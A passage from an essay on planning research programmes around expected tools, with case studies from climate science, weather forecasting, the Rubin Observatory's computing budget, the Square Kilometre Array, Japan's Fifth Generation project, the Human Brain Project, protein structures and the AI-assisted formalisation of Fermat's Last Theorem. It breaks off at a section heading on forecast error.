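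Combining evidence helps because independent errors partly cancel. If three unrelated estimates each have an uncertainty of 1.5°C, their average has an uncertainty of 1.5/√3, or about 0.9°C. If all three share an error, the average has it too and looks more certain than it should. Sherwood and colleagues tested for this by changing their assumptions, which widened the range to at most 2.3–4.5°C. Some scientists still disagree, including James Hansen, whose group supplied some of the models for the 1979 estimate. He and his colleagues argued in 2023 for a value of about 4.8°C.

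Computers were essential to this work too, for example in simulating small patches of cloud in great detail. They improved particular pieces of evidence, but people still had to find the evidence and judge how far to trust it.

### Why weather forecasts get corrected and climate projections mostly do not

The European Centre issues its main forecast at least twice a day, so it gets more than 700 chances a year to find out where its model is wrong. Bauer and colleagues regard this as a fundamental advantage over many other sciences, because forecasters can try a change and soon know whether it helps. Climate modellers cannot check their models this quickly. They have only one planet to observe, its carbon dioxide has risen by only about half since before the Industrial Revolution, and its oceans will take centuries to adjust fully. Air pollution has also hidden some of the warming by reflecting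 sunlight.

A model can forecast the weather well and still have the wrong climate sensitivity. Doubling carbon dioxide changes the Earth's energy balance by about 4 watts per square metre, less than 2% of the sunlight the planet absorbs. An error of that size in how clouds respond to warming would hardly affect next week's weather, but it could change long-term warming by a degree or more. Daily forecasts still help a little in checking climate models, because many of a model's systematic errors first appear on a small scale within hours. Predicting how an AI system will behave in situations that nobody can safely test looks more like projecting the climate than forecasting the weather.

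### The five questions

1. **Was the tool's improvement measurable?** Computer speed was, and so was forecast skill from 1955 onwards. With climate sensitivity, researchers could measure how fast their computers were but not how far their answers were from the truth.

2. **Was there a physical or economic reason to expect it?** Not in 1922. Richardson wrote that computing faster than the weather might be possible "some day in the dim future" and called it a dream. By 1946 von Neumann could estimate how much calculation a forecast needed and compare it with the machine he was designing. After that, the many other buyers of computers paid for most of the progress.

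3. **What did the programme do in the meantime?** For more than twenty years there was no programme. The mathematicians who discovered the limit on time steps were studying equations in general, not trying to rescue Richardson's method. Von Neumann's project was the first to build the tool and prepare for it together, with meteorologists as one of its four groups. Because they had their equations ready, they could use ENIAC when their own computer was late.

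4. **Could anyone check the tool's output?** For weather, anyone with a barometer could do so the next day. Daily checking is also why the European Centre could put a learned model into service although nobody can fully follow its reasoning. For climate sensitivity, the best check was whether several separate kinds of evidence agreed.

5. **What did it cost if the tool was late?** Richardson's attempt cost little money, but its spectacular failure discouraged others from following him, and forecasting improved slowly until the 1950s. The long wait for a better estimate of climate sensitivity was potentially more expensive. Governments had to decide how much to cut emissions while the highest likely figure for warming was three times the lowest.

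## Digital sky surveys

A sky survey systematically photographs a large part of the sky so that astronomers can search the results for whatever interests them. Like weather services, which replace their computers every few years and run them on the latest observations, astronomers planning a survey can put off buying most of their computers. But they have to choose the telescope long before then.

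A large mirror takes years to cast and polish, and engineers have to design the camera to match it. In 2008, the University of Arizona cast the main mirror for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. Rubin Observatory's *2026-07-10 Early Operations Update -> Start of LSST* (2026) dates the start of the observatory's ten-year Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST) to the night of 29 June 2026. If the survey runs to schedule, its last images will arrive 28 years after the casting. The mirror and camera largely determine how much data the survey will produce, so the planners could estimate early how much computing they would need, but not what it would cost.

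### The Sloan survey

Astronomers began planning the Sloan Digital Sky Survey in the late 1980s, when large surveys still used photographic plates. They chose a camera with 30 large electronic detectors, about 120 million pixels in all, although such detectors were still hard to make. They also counted on computers becoming cheap enough to handle the output, which they did. The telescope, camera and software all took longer than expected. The camera took its first pictures in 1998, and regular observing began in 2000, several years late.

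The Sloan team first built its catalogue on an object-oriented database, a new type that looked promising in the 1990s, but searches were too slow. With help from Jim Gray of Microsoft, the team moved to an ordinary relational database, which stores data in linked tables and had far more commercial customers. The survey's first phase ended in 2005 with the planned map of galaxies unfinished, and the team completed it during an extension to 2008.

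### What Rubin's planners expected computing to cost

Rubin's camera has 3.2 billion pixels, about 25 times as many as Sloan's. In *Software Architecture and System Design of Rubin Observatory*, O'Mullane, Economou and colleagues (2022) expected it to take an image about every 40 seconds and produce around 20 terabytes of data a night. Computers compare each image with earlier ones and, within two minutes, send out an alert about anything that has moved, changed or appeared. About once a year they also reprocess every image taken since the survey began.

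This reprocessing makes the workload grow steadily. If the first year's images take one unit of work, the tenth year's reprocessing takes ten and the whole survey takes 55. If the price of computing falls by a fraction r each year, the work in year n costs

n·(1 − r)^(n−1)

times as much as the work in year 1. When prices fall by 10% a year, the tenth year costs 3.9 times as much as the first, and the whole survey costs 30 times as much. When they fall by 30% a year, the cost peaks in the third year and the whole survey costs just under ten times as much as its first year.

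In *Cloud technical assesment*, written for the Rubin Observatory, O’Mullane and Swinbank (2018) gave an optimistic yearly fall in processor prices of 30% and a pessimistic one of 10%. For disks they listed 20% and 10%, but disk prices in their forecast fall by 30% a year. In *DM sizing model and cost plan for construction and operations*, O’Mullane, Dubois and colleagues (2021) used more cautious rates, which they had agreed with SLAC, the California laboratory that runs the observatory's US data facility.

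The Rubin Observatory would still need about twelve times as many processor cores in its tenth year as in its first. Dubois (2022), in *Rubin Observatory Multi-Site Testing*, expected SLAC to need about 1,700 cores in the first year and 20,000 in the tenth to finish its share of the reprocessing in 200 days. SLAC does a quarter of this work, a French centre does half and a British one does the rest, so the three together would need about 7,000 cores at first and 80,000 by the tenth year.

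Processors were nevertheless a tiny part of the American bill. The 2021 plan gives these costs for the US data facility from 2024 to 2033:

| Item | Planned cost | Assumed yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Disks and tape | $33 million | 5% |
| Hosting, including power, racks and support | $19 million | None |
| Database machines | $13 million | 8% |
| Processors, after French and British contributions | $2 million | 10% |

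Storage prices therefore mattered most. O'Mullane, Dubois and colleagues write that the cumulative estimate would halve if storage prices fell by 15% a year instead of 5%. That is more plausible for the storage bill than for the total. With the equipment in Chile included, storage accounts for $38 million of a $76 million total, so halving the total would require free disks and tape. When the total is recalculated from the plan's yearly purchases, a 15% yearly fall cuts it by about 31%. If storage prices did not fall at all, the total would rise by about the same amount, $23 million.

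### Forecasts, quotes and the price rises of 2026

The table gives the 2018 forecast's middle estimates, which can be compared with prices the planners used later. Processor prices are per billion calculations a second, and are rough because the planners changed how they measured speed.

| Item and year | 2018 forecast | Price in later plans |
|---|---|---|
| Disk, per terabyte, 2019 | $152 | $135 |
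| Disk, per terabyte, 2021 | $74 | $70 or $135 |
| Processor, 2019 | $5.76 | $6.05 (AMD) or $10.94 (Intel) |
| Processor, 2021 | $2.82 | $3.32 (AMD) or $10.94 (Intel) |

The lower prices stayed close to the forecast, while the higher ones did not fall between 2019 and 2021. The two disk prices for 2021 came from SLAC and from the Illinois supercomputing centre that had been housing the project's data. If prices fell 5% a year, the higher price would take almost 13 years to reach the lower one, so the choice of supplier affected the price more than several years of waiting.

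StoreHub (2026), a university project on data storage, calls the surge in memory and storage prices in 2025 and 2026 the sharpest on record, and reports that it is widening the gap between what academics can afford and what the leading systems use. Presidio, a technology supplier with an interest in encouraging customers to buy early, reports that contract prices for main memory rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. It puts the average increase for servers at about 30% and links the shortage to the construction of data centres.

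AI systems use large amounts of memory and storage. According to Tom's Hardware, one rack of a new Nvidia AI system holds $1 million or more of flash storage, compared with almost none in an earlier model. Tom's Hardware also reports a contract price for memory of $12 to $16 per gigabyte. At that price, the 512 gigabytes of memory in each processing machine that Rubin planned to buy would cost $6,100 to $8,200, whereas the 2021 plan budgeted $13,000 for the whole machine.

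In May 2026 the observatory's director listed "managing realized risk of computing hardware price inflation" among the data facility's highest priorities (Blum, 2026, *Rubin Observatory Update*). Blum does not name AI as the cause or give the extra cost. Flash makes up about 1% of planned US storage spending, so hard disk prices matter much more to Rubin. The facility was also seeking comments on "lifecycle-based" storage, which usually means moving older data to cheaper media.

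### Delaying a purchase

Butler, Lim and O'Mullane (2019), in *DM sizing model and purchase plan for the remainder of construction*, considered leaving the hardware for the survey's first year to the operations budget. They valued this option at $9.4 million, the difference between the $14 million left for hardware and the $4.6 million needed to get through testing. Most of that was a transfer between budgets rather than a saving. With the price falls they assumed, a year's delay would have saved about $0.7 million on a purchase of $10.7 million. Jefferson Lab's plan to buy its processor cores late had offered a similar saving of 6%.

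Buying hardware late was more useful as protection against delays to the telescope. In 2019 the planners expected the survey's first year to be fiscal year 2023. By 2022 they expected full operations in late 2024. LSST UK (2023) then reported another change of schedule, after a vacuum leak delayed delivery of the camera and part of the dome failed. The 2021 plan called for replacing processing machines after three years and storage after five. Processing machines bought in 2023 would have been due for replacement in 2026, just as the survey began.

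The observatory exchanged this risk for the risk that hardware prices would not fall as planned. At the plan's assumed rates, a three-year delay should have made storage 14% cheaper and processors 27% cheaper, but hardware prices were rising steeply in the year the survey started.

### Renting computers instead of buying them

When astronomers began designing the survey around 2000, no company rented out computing and storage on the scale they would need. Amazon launched its main computing and storage services in 2006. In 2018, O'Mullane and Swinbank estimated that the project would spend $13.6 million through 2022 if it bought hardware and $19.8 million if it rented from Amazon. Without the charges for moving data out of Amazon's system, renting would have cost $11.7 million.

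In May 2020 the US Department of Energy still had to choose who would run the observatory's US data facility (Rubin Observatory, 2020). The observatory first needed the cloud when funding arrangements suddenly changed, and it moved to a temporary facility on Google Cloud. O'Mullane, Economou and colleagues call the move painless and credit an early decision to package programs in containers, which hold everything a program needs to run on a different computer. The engineers had avoided tying their software to one data center, even though they had not planned for this move.

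The observatory now keeps most data at SLAC, because cloud storage is expensive, and runs its science platform on Google's computers. Astronomers use the platform to analyse data through a web browser, and the observatory can rent more capacity when many of them are working. Blum's list of priorities includes better data transfer from SLAC to Google.

### What the observatory could not buy late

The mirror, camera and network had to come first. O'Mullane, Economou and colleagues describe the 100-gigabit-per-second connection from Chile as an early investment. It should deliver each image to California within seven seconds, and no number of cheap processors at SLAC could make up for a slow connection.

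The software also took years. Before their own camera existed, Rubin's programmers practised on images from Hyper Suprime-Cam, a Japanese camera in Hawaii. Under the 2021 plan, they would reprocess a small set every month and a much larger one twice a year. They timed the programs and multiplied the results by 1.5 or 2.5 to allow for unfinished steps. Their estimate, about 21,000 core-hours per terabyte, was almost the same as the figure for the Dark Energy Survey, which had already processed its images.

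This practice also helped reduce the hardware the survey would need. Between 2019 and 2021, the estimate of disk space for the first year fell 30%, from 64 petabytes to 45 (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), partly because the planners had measured the programs' output more carefully and decided to keep fewer intermediate files. The assumed fall in storage prices would have saved about 10% over the same two years.

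Rubin also built its own database, Qserv, because astronomers often need to search an entire table, and the largest table will have more than a trillion rows. Qserv lets many searches share one pass through the data. The organisation that employs its developers compared it with commercial alternatives, including Google's BigQuery, and found it the best value for searching the catalogue. So far, this specialised database has done better than Sloan's first one. The observatory will also publish its tables in a widely used file format, as a backup and for analyses that Qserv may handle badly.

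### Where the survey stands in late 2026

Rubin Observatory's *Pre-LSST 20260619* (2026) lists about 84,000 visits, including tests, by mid-June, before the survey's official start. A visit is one look at a patch of sky, normally lasting 30 seconds. If each visit produced one compressed image of about 6.4 gigabytes, the size given in the 2021 plan, the total would be roughly half a petabyte. The whole survey should produce about 100 petabytes.

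Rubin Observatory began issuing public alerts on 24 February and released an early version of Data Preview 2 on 27 July. According to Blum, processing the preview's roughly 30,000 visits, about 1% of the full survey, took 90 days. The first full data release should contain about ten times as much data as the preview.

Observing has been slower. Rubin Observatory's *2026-02-06 Early Operations Update* (2026) reported that a suspected vacuum leak in the camera stopped night observations in early February. Two weeks after the survey began, a storm left up to 1.8 metres of snow on the summit and blocked the road. Staff were still trying to clear the road in early August, according to Rubin Observatory (2026). The telescope was observing again by mid-November, but then the camera's cooling system needed repairs.

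Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) reports that the telescope resumed observing on 26 November after eleven lost nights. It made 234 visits that week, nearly all on that shortened night. The 2021 plan allowed for up to 1,000 visits on a full night, and the computers had been ready for more data than the telescope could supply.

### The Square Kilometre Array

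A radio telescope can depend on future computers much more directly than the Rubin Observatory, which can store its images and process them later. The Square Kilometre Array (SKA), under construction in Australia and South Africa, will combine signals from many thousands of antennas. The intermediate data take up too much space to keep for long, so computers must process them soon after they arrive. If the computers are too slow, the SKA must observe less or lose information.

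Early designs for the full Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a radio telescope, assumed an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion calculations a second. In 2012, when the world's fastest supercomputer was more than 50 times too slow, IBM and ASTRON, the Dutch radio astronomy institute, started a five-year research project on computing for the SKA. An exascale machine first appeared on the public ranking of supercomputers in 2022.

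The SKA's member countries scaled back the project to limit its cost. In 2013 they capped the construction cost of the first phase at €650 million. In 2015 they deferred one of three planned telescopes, halved the number of low-frequency antennas to about 130,000, and cut the number of dishes from 254 to 197. A 2017 cost review included the option of starting with a smaller supercomputer and expanding it later.

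The antenna cuts also made the computing easier. The telescope compares the signals from every pair of dishes, and n dishes make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Going from 254 dishes to 197 removes 22% of the dishes but 40% of the pairs, from 32,131 to 19,306. The supercomputer can still grow later, but the extra speed will help only with data that the SKA has kept.

### The five questions

1. **Was the tool's improvement measurable?** Yes, but planners had to choose the right measure. O’Mullane and Swinbank point out that the price of a machine usually stays about the same while its power increases, so they forecast the price of a given amount of computing. Even for 2017, a year that had already ended, their estimates for processors ranged from $4.40 to $53 per billion calculations a second, depending on the equipment and how efficiently it ran.

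2. **Was there a physical or economic reason to expect it?** There was an economic one, since other buyers of computers paid for most of the progress, as they had for weather forecasting. In 2026 their demand also left Rubin competing with much richer customers for the same parts.

3. **What did the programme do in the meantime?** Rubin built the telescope, wrote software and tested it on other cameras' images. It also took 1,792 exposures with a smaller camera in late 2024. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026) describes the resulting data, which astronomers used for papers on star clusters, asteroids and faint galaxies before the main survey began.

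4. **Could anyone check the tool's output?** Yes, because Rubin should photograph each part of its main survey area about 825 times, and a false detection is unlikely to keep reappearing in the same place. The observatory also keeps the raw images permanently, so programmers who find a mistake can correct it in the next year's reprocessing.

5. **What did it cost if the tool was late?** For Rubin's yearly catalogues, mainly time. With a third of the planned processors, a 200-day reprocessing would take 600 days, but the images would be safe. Late alerts would do more harm, because an exploding star may fade before another telescope can look at it. The SKA has more to lose, since it cannot keep most of its intermediate data until a faster computer arrives.

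## Programmes whose tool came late, did too little or was overtaken

The genome project, the weather services and the Rubin Observatory all got tools close to the ones their planners had counted on, but four other programmes turned out differently. Engineers in Japan built fast logic machines, but hardly anyone had a use for them. European neuroscientists set out to simulate the human brain without knowing enough biology to do it. American laboratories spent 15 years finding faster ways to determine the shapes of proteins, and five years after that work ended an AI system could predict most of them. Mathematicians in London were less than two years into a five-year project when AI agents finished its best-known part in 11 days.

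### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year programme to build computers for AI. It spent about ¥54 billion, roughly $400 million at 1992 exchange rates, and the country's large electronics companies lent it researchers. The planners wanted machines that could understand speech, answer questions from large stores of knowledge, and translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

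The planners bet on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given the fact that Anna is Ben's mother and the rule that every mother is her child's parent, the computer concludes that Anna is Ben's parent. Each such step is called a logical inference. Computers of the early 1980s made 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second. The planners aimed for 100 million to a billion, with many processors working on different inferences at once.

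The engineers reached the lower end of that range. By 1992 they had built several parallel machines, and a theorem-proving program running on them had settled some open questions in algebra. But the programme had not produced the promised translation and speech systems that had made it famous. In June 1992, Andrew Pollack reported in *The New York Times* that Japan's computer industry did not want the technology and that the ministry would give the software away. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the research, replied that outsiders had exaggerated the programme's aims from the start.

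One explanation is that ordinary computers caught up. Suppose a specialised machine is k times as fast as an ordinary one when engineers begin to design it, and ordinary machines double in speed every 18 months. The advantage then lasts

18·log₂(k) months,

which is about five years for a tenfold lead. If the machine takes four years to design and build, its buyers get one good year. Better compilers, the programs that translate code for a particular processor, also made logic programs run faster on ordinary machines. In a follow-on project, the Japanese researchers adapted their own software to run on standard workstations.

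Critics also blamed the programming language. To keep many processors busy, its designers had each process commit to one rule and never go back to try another. The language therefore lost the automatic search through alternatives that had made logic programming attractive for AI.

A machine a thousand times as fast would probably not have made the applications work. People still had to write down the rules of a language and the facts about the world needed to interpret a sentence, and there were far too many of both. Translation and speech recognition eventually became good through programs that learn from large collections of examples. These programs also needed fast computers but made little use of logical inference.

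### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Commission selected the Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme with an expected budget of about €1 billion. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led it, wanted to combine what biologists knew about the brain in ever larger simulations and eventually simulate a whole human brain. That would take an exascale computer, which early designs for the Square Kilometre Array also assumed. The Human Brain Project's planners hoped to have one around the start of the 2020s.

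Many neuroscientists thought computers were the wrong thing to wait for, and a simulation run in Japan that same year shows why. Researchers used one of the world's fastest supercomputers to simulate 1.73 billion nerve cells, about 2% of the number in a human brain, with 10.4 trillion connections. One second of activity took 40 minutes to compute. The researchers connected the cells at random because they wanted to test the software and because nobody had a map of the real connections, which a faster computer would not have provided.

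Even a complete wiring map would not have been enough. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm with 302 nerve cells in 1986. Any modern computer can simulate that many cells, so the worm offered an easy test of the whole plan, with only the biological questions left to answer. Yet nearly three decades later nobody could reliably predict the worm's behaviour from its wiring, partly because the map did not show how strong each connection was or whether it excited or inhibited the receiving cell.

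The benefit of a faster tool depends on how much of the work it speeds up. If a share f of the work is computing and the new computer is k times as fast, the project takes

(1 − f) + f/k

of the original time. When computing is a tenth of the work, a computer 1,000 times as fast saves just under 10%. When it is nine-tenths, the same computer makes the project about ten times as fast. Weather forecasters were much closer to the second situation once they had good equations and observations, whereas brain researchers in 2013 were still looking for the equivalent of both.

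The dispute became public in 2014, after the project's leaders dropped a group studying cognition from their core plan for the next phase. In July more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter in which they called the project too narrow and badly run, asked for an independent review and threatened a boycott. About 800 people eventually signed the letter. The project agreed to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. In March 2015 the mediators largely sided with the critics. They told the project to bring back research on cognition, reform its management and stop raising unrealistic expectations. The directors dissolved the three-person executive committee that included Markram.

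After that, the project concentrated on shared data and software. By the time it ended in September 2023, it had spent about €607 million, €406 million of it from the European Union. Its researchers had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers that imitate nerve cells in hardware, a public platform for brain data and more than 3,000 papers. They had also built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures, and doctors were testing these in a clinical trial. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who had taken part, still thought the project had not led to a comprehensive or original understanding of the brain.

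The computers were only slightly late. The first exascale machine appeared in the United States in 2022, and Jülich opened Europe's first in 2025. If the project had kept its original plan, its researchers would have spent its last years waiting for a machine they did not know how to use.

### The Protein Structure Initiative

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape by X-ray crystallography, researchers purify the protein, crystallize it, and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays. Many proteins never form a usable crystal. In 2000 the NIH started the Protein Structure Initiative to make finding protein structures faster and cheaper. Its laboratories would determine the structures of one or a few proteins from each family, and researchers would then model the rest by computer.

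| Phase | Budget | New structures | Average cost per structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | $270 million | about 1,100 | $245,000 |
| 2005–2010 | $325 million | about 3,700 | $88,000 |

The average cost per structure fell by almost two-thirds, because robots could test thousands of ways to grow crystals from tiny drops of protein. Still, after ten years the programme had produced less than half of the 10,000 structures its planners had hoped for. A third phase, with about $290 million, concentrated on proteins of particular biological interest. The NIH ended the programme in 2015.

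Many structural biologists had wanted the programme to end sooner. In 2007, Gregory Petsko called it an idea whose time had gone. Structures had become cheaper, but critics complained mainly that they were not the ones biologists needed. The laboratories chose proteins because their structures were likely to be new, while biologists wanted the structures of proteins they were already studying.

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, changed the comparison in 2020. It compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together are probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold learned to predict a protein's shape from such clues by training on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures that laboratories have determined. By 2022 DeepMind had published more than 200 million predictions. Predictions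 are not always reliable, but the first release had high-confidence predictions for 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, compared with the 17% that decades of laboratory work had covered.

The nearly $900 million spent on the programme was arguably not wasted, even though a computer would soon do the same job almost for free. Nobody could have relied on AlphaFold in 2000, and it could not have been trained without the archive, so the programme in effect prepared for a tool that its planners did not foresee.

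The programme supplied roughly 7,000 structures, about 5% of the archive in 2018, when DeepMind stopped collecting training data for AlphaFold. They were more varied than most, so their share of the archive understates their contribution. But when Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold as an open system called OpenFold, they found that training on 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual set, gave nearly the same accuracy. DeepMind could therefore probably have built AlphaFold without the programme's structures, although not without the archive.

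The programme may have helped more by providing tests. Every two years, researchers who predict protein structures compete on proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet released. These proteins make an excellent held-out benchmark because the competitors have not seen the answers. In several rounds, most of them came from the American programme and similar ones abroad. Without such a test, it would have taken longer to establish which methods worked, and AlphaFold's success in 2020 would have been less convincing. The programme was therefore partly groundwork, though an expensive form of it. A planner who had known what was coming would have spent money on varied structures and regular tests, and much less on making crystals cheaper to produce.

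### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that* notes that formalisation was not meant to settle the problem, since mathematicians already accepted the proof.

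Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to do this in 2024, with £1 million over five years from a British research council. The online mathematics magazine *Plus* describes the original aim as reducing the theorem to results known in the 1980s. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, he also promised the funder that he would contribute basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and create a document for exploring a modern version of the proof.

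Buzzard did not plan the project around AI. In an article that nymnympseudonym had reposted on a discussion site by June 2026, Buzzard had yet to see an AI advance that would help, but thought that a tool able to deal with the proof quickly might appear within five years. In an April lecture, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) still expected to discuss automatic formalisation as something that might help "further along the line". Anthropic's agents began their successful run four months later.

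Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the agents' run to 7–17 August 2026. A small team started it, and people wrote no mathematics or Lean code beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told the agents what to do next, for example to finish a theorem by Barry Mazur that the proof needs.

Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng designed with collaborators at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which others, so dozens of agents could see what still needed proving and work on different parts at once. Each theorem has a description in ordinary language, which helped the agents find and reuse one another's results. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others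 usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones.

On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening. The platform was soon no longer essential. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running a newer model reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database.

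The agents relied on earlier work by people. They built on Mathlib and followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's proof, and their opening steps follow the plan that Buzzard's project had published. They also adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier one that had proved the theorem for many exponents. According to Xena, the agents' main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, so the proof needs the earlier project's result for the smaller ones.

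Most of the rest was new. The agents wrote about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib contains, and the final proof uses 29,511 of their theorems. But line counts are a poor measure of how much the agents relied on people's work, because Mathlib supplied definitions that mathematicians had spent years getting right. Nobody has reported how the agents would have done without Mathlib or Buzzard's plan.

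Buzzard ran the standard checking program on the code, and it passed. He thought the result added essentially nothing to mathematics, because hardly anyone doubted the theorem. But he was excited that agents might do the same for recent research, where they could expose gaps in published arguments and take some of the work off referees.

The agents achieved the first of the three things Buzzard had promised and also proved the older results. They did not attempt the other two. Their code is not in a form that Mathlib would accept, and they formalised an older version of the proof than the one Buzzard wants people to explore. The project is therefore continuing.

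In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think the agents' code probably has little lasting value. That sounds very different from Buzzard's comment to Anthropic a few weeks earlier that such code was now robust enough to build on. The agents had certainly kept building on their own work. But people want to generalise a formal proof, connect it to other subjects and improve its definitions, and they have to be able to read it to do so.

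An earlier case supports their pessimism. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results about packing spheres in higher dimensions while a human team was still formalising them. The team tried to clean up the AI's code for the eight-dimensional result, found this more trouble than it was worth, and started again with a great deal of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues argue that a bad formalisation can be worse than none, because it may discourage people from making a good one.

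Projects overtaken by a tool may have lost some of the benefits of doing the work by hand. Avigad and colleagues describe the pleasure of noticing, while formalising by hand, that a concept could be simpler or more general. A person who receives a finished proof is less likely to notice this. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) reports that a doctoral student began to wonder what the point was after ChatGPT immediately proved a lemma the student had been stuck on, and that a postdoctoral researcher was considering leaving the field. These anecdotes are about AI in mathematics generally, but a project that trains people can lose a good deal if those people give up.

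The costs are hard to compare. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates $300,000 by multiplying the roughly six billion tokens of text the agents produced by the list price of a similar model. The estimate leaves out the failed attempts, the text the agents read and the salaries of the people involved, while Buzzard's £1 million also pays for the library and the document.

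Formal proofs have become easy to write but are still hard to review. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has a backlog of about 3,000 proposed additions, more than 600 of them awaiting review. The library does not accept reviews by AI, and its reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. Adding more AI agents would currently make the queue longer.

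### Comparing the four programmes

The five questions bring out how different these disappointments were.

| Question | Fifth Generation | Human Brain Project | Protein Structure Initiative | Fermat project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the tool's improvement measurable? | Yes, in inferences per second | Yes for computers, but not for knowledge of the brain | Yes, in cost per structure | Lean could check each new proof, but nobody had a reliable trend to extend |
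| Was there a reason to expect it? | Parallel machines were feasible, but had few other buyers | Many other buyers wanted faster computers | Robots could speed up a known method | AI companies had their own reasons to improve it |
| What did the programme do in the meantime? | Built machines and software for them | Simulated small circuits, then built atlases and shared tools | Determined structures while improving the method | Wrote definitions, a plan and part of the proof |
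| Could anyone check the output? | Yes, by running the programs | Only in part, because the brain data were incomplete | Yes, against X-ray measurements | Yes for correctness, but not for usefulness |
| What did it cost if the tool was late, or a different one came first? | Most of the specialised hardware and software lost its purpose | Late computers mattered little, because biology was the limit | Cheaper crystals lost much of their value, but the structures did not | The reduction to 1980s results lost its novelty, but the other two aims remained |

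Only the Human Brain Project depended mainly on a tool that others were building, and that tool arrived nearly on time. Both it and the Fifth Generation project had a clear measure of computer speed, which improved roughly as planned, but neither project achieved the results that people wanted. A good trend can therefore make a plan look safer than it is if the trend measures something other than the main obstacle.

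Planners can sometimes test whether a faster computer would help by giving a slow one extra time, as the US weather agency does. The Japanese planners could have checked whether a translation program became accurate when it had a whole night for each sentence. If it didn't, a faster machine would have produced the same bad translations in less time. Alignment researchers could give today's agents ten times as long on a hard-to-supervise task, but they would also need a trustworthy way to tell whether the answers had improved, which they lack for such tasks.

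The test would not have helped the protein programme or Buzzard, whose methods worked. Their risk was that someone else would find another method, and neither could have predicted when. Part of their work stayed useful because they had put it where any later tool could use it. AlphaFold could learn from structures in a public archive regardless of how a laboratory had obtained them, and Anthropic's agents could import definitions that Mathlib's contributors had written for other people. By contrast, software for a parallel logic machine was useful mainly to the very few owners of such machines.

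## How well the arrival of tools has been forecast

Some tools are much easier to forecast than AlphaFold or Anthropic's mathematical agents were. Studies that score old predictions suggest that forecasters are fairly good at extending a measured trend and much worse at guessing which inventions will exist by a certain year.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight judges with scientific backgrounds rate each prediction from 1 (remarkable, and had come true) to 5 (baffling), as Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% passed.

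The judges gave their best ratings to predictions of cheap long-distance communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to predictions of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. Albright found that about 80% of the predictions in computing and communications were right, but fewer than half in other fields were. He thought steady trends had made computing and communications easier to predict.

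Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the innovations to arrive, which would make them very overconfident. A second list of 25 "less likely" innovations supports this reading. Its odds are equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener presumably put everything on the main list above 83%. It is harder to say whether 45% is a poor score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same innovations. Some entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were also so vague that the judges disagreed about them.

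### Extending a trend

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from industrial chemicals to memory chips. For each technology, they fitted the formulas to costs up to a past date and then predicted the later costs.

Moore's law and Wright's law did about equally well at forecasting the cost of technologies, with Wright's law slightly better, mainly over long periods. In its general form, Moore's law implies that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, implies that cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles.

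The difference between the two laws matters when deciding whether a programme should wait, because progress comes with time alone under Moore's law, as the models of waiting assume, whereas under Wright's law a tool improves only as people make more of it. The two laws are hard to tell apart in the data because production has usually grown exponentially too. If total production grows at a rate g and cost is proportional to total production to the power −w, cost falls at the steady rate w·g, as Moore's law predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that when one law gives a large error, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

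### How the error grows

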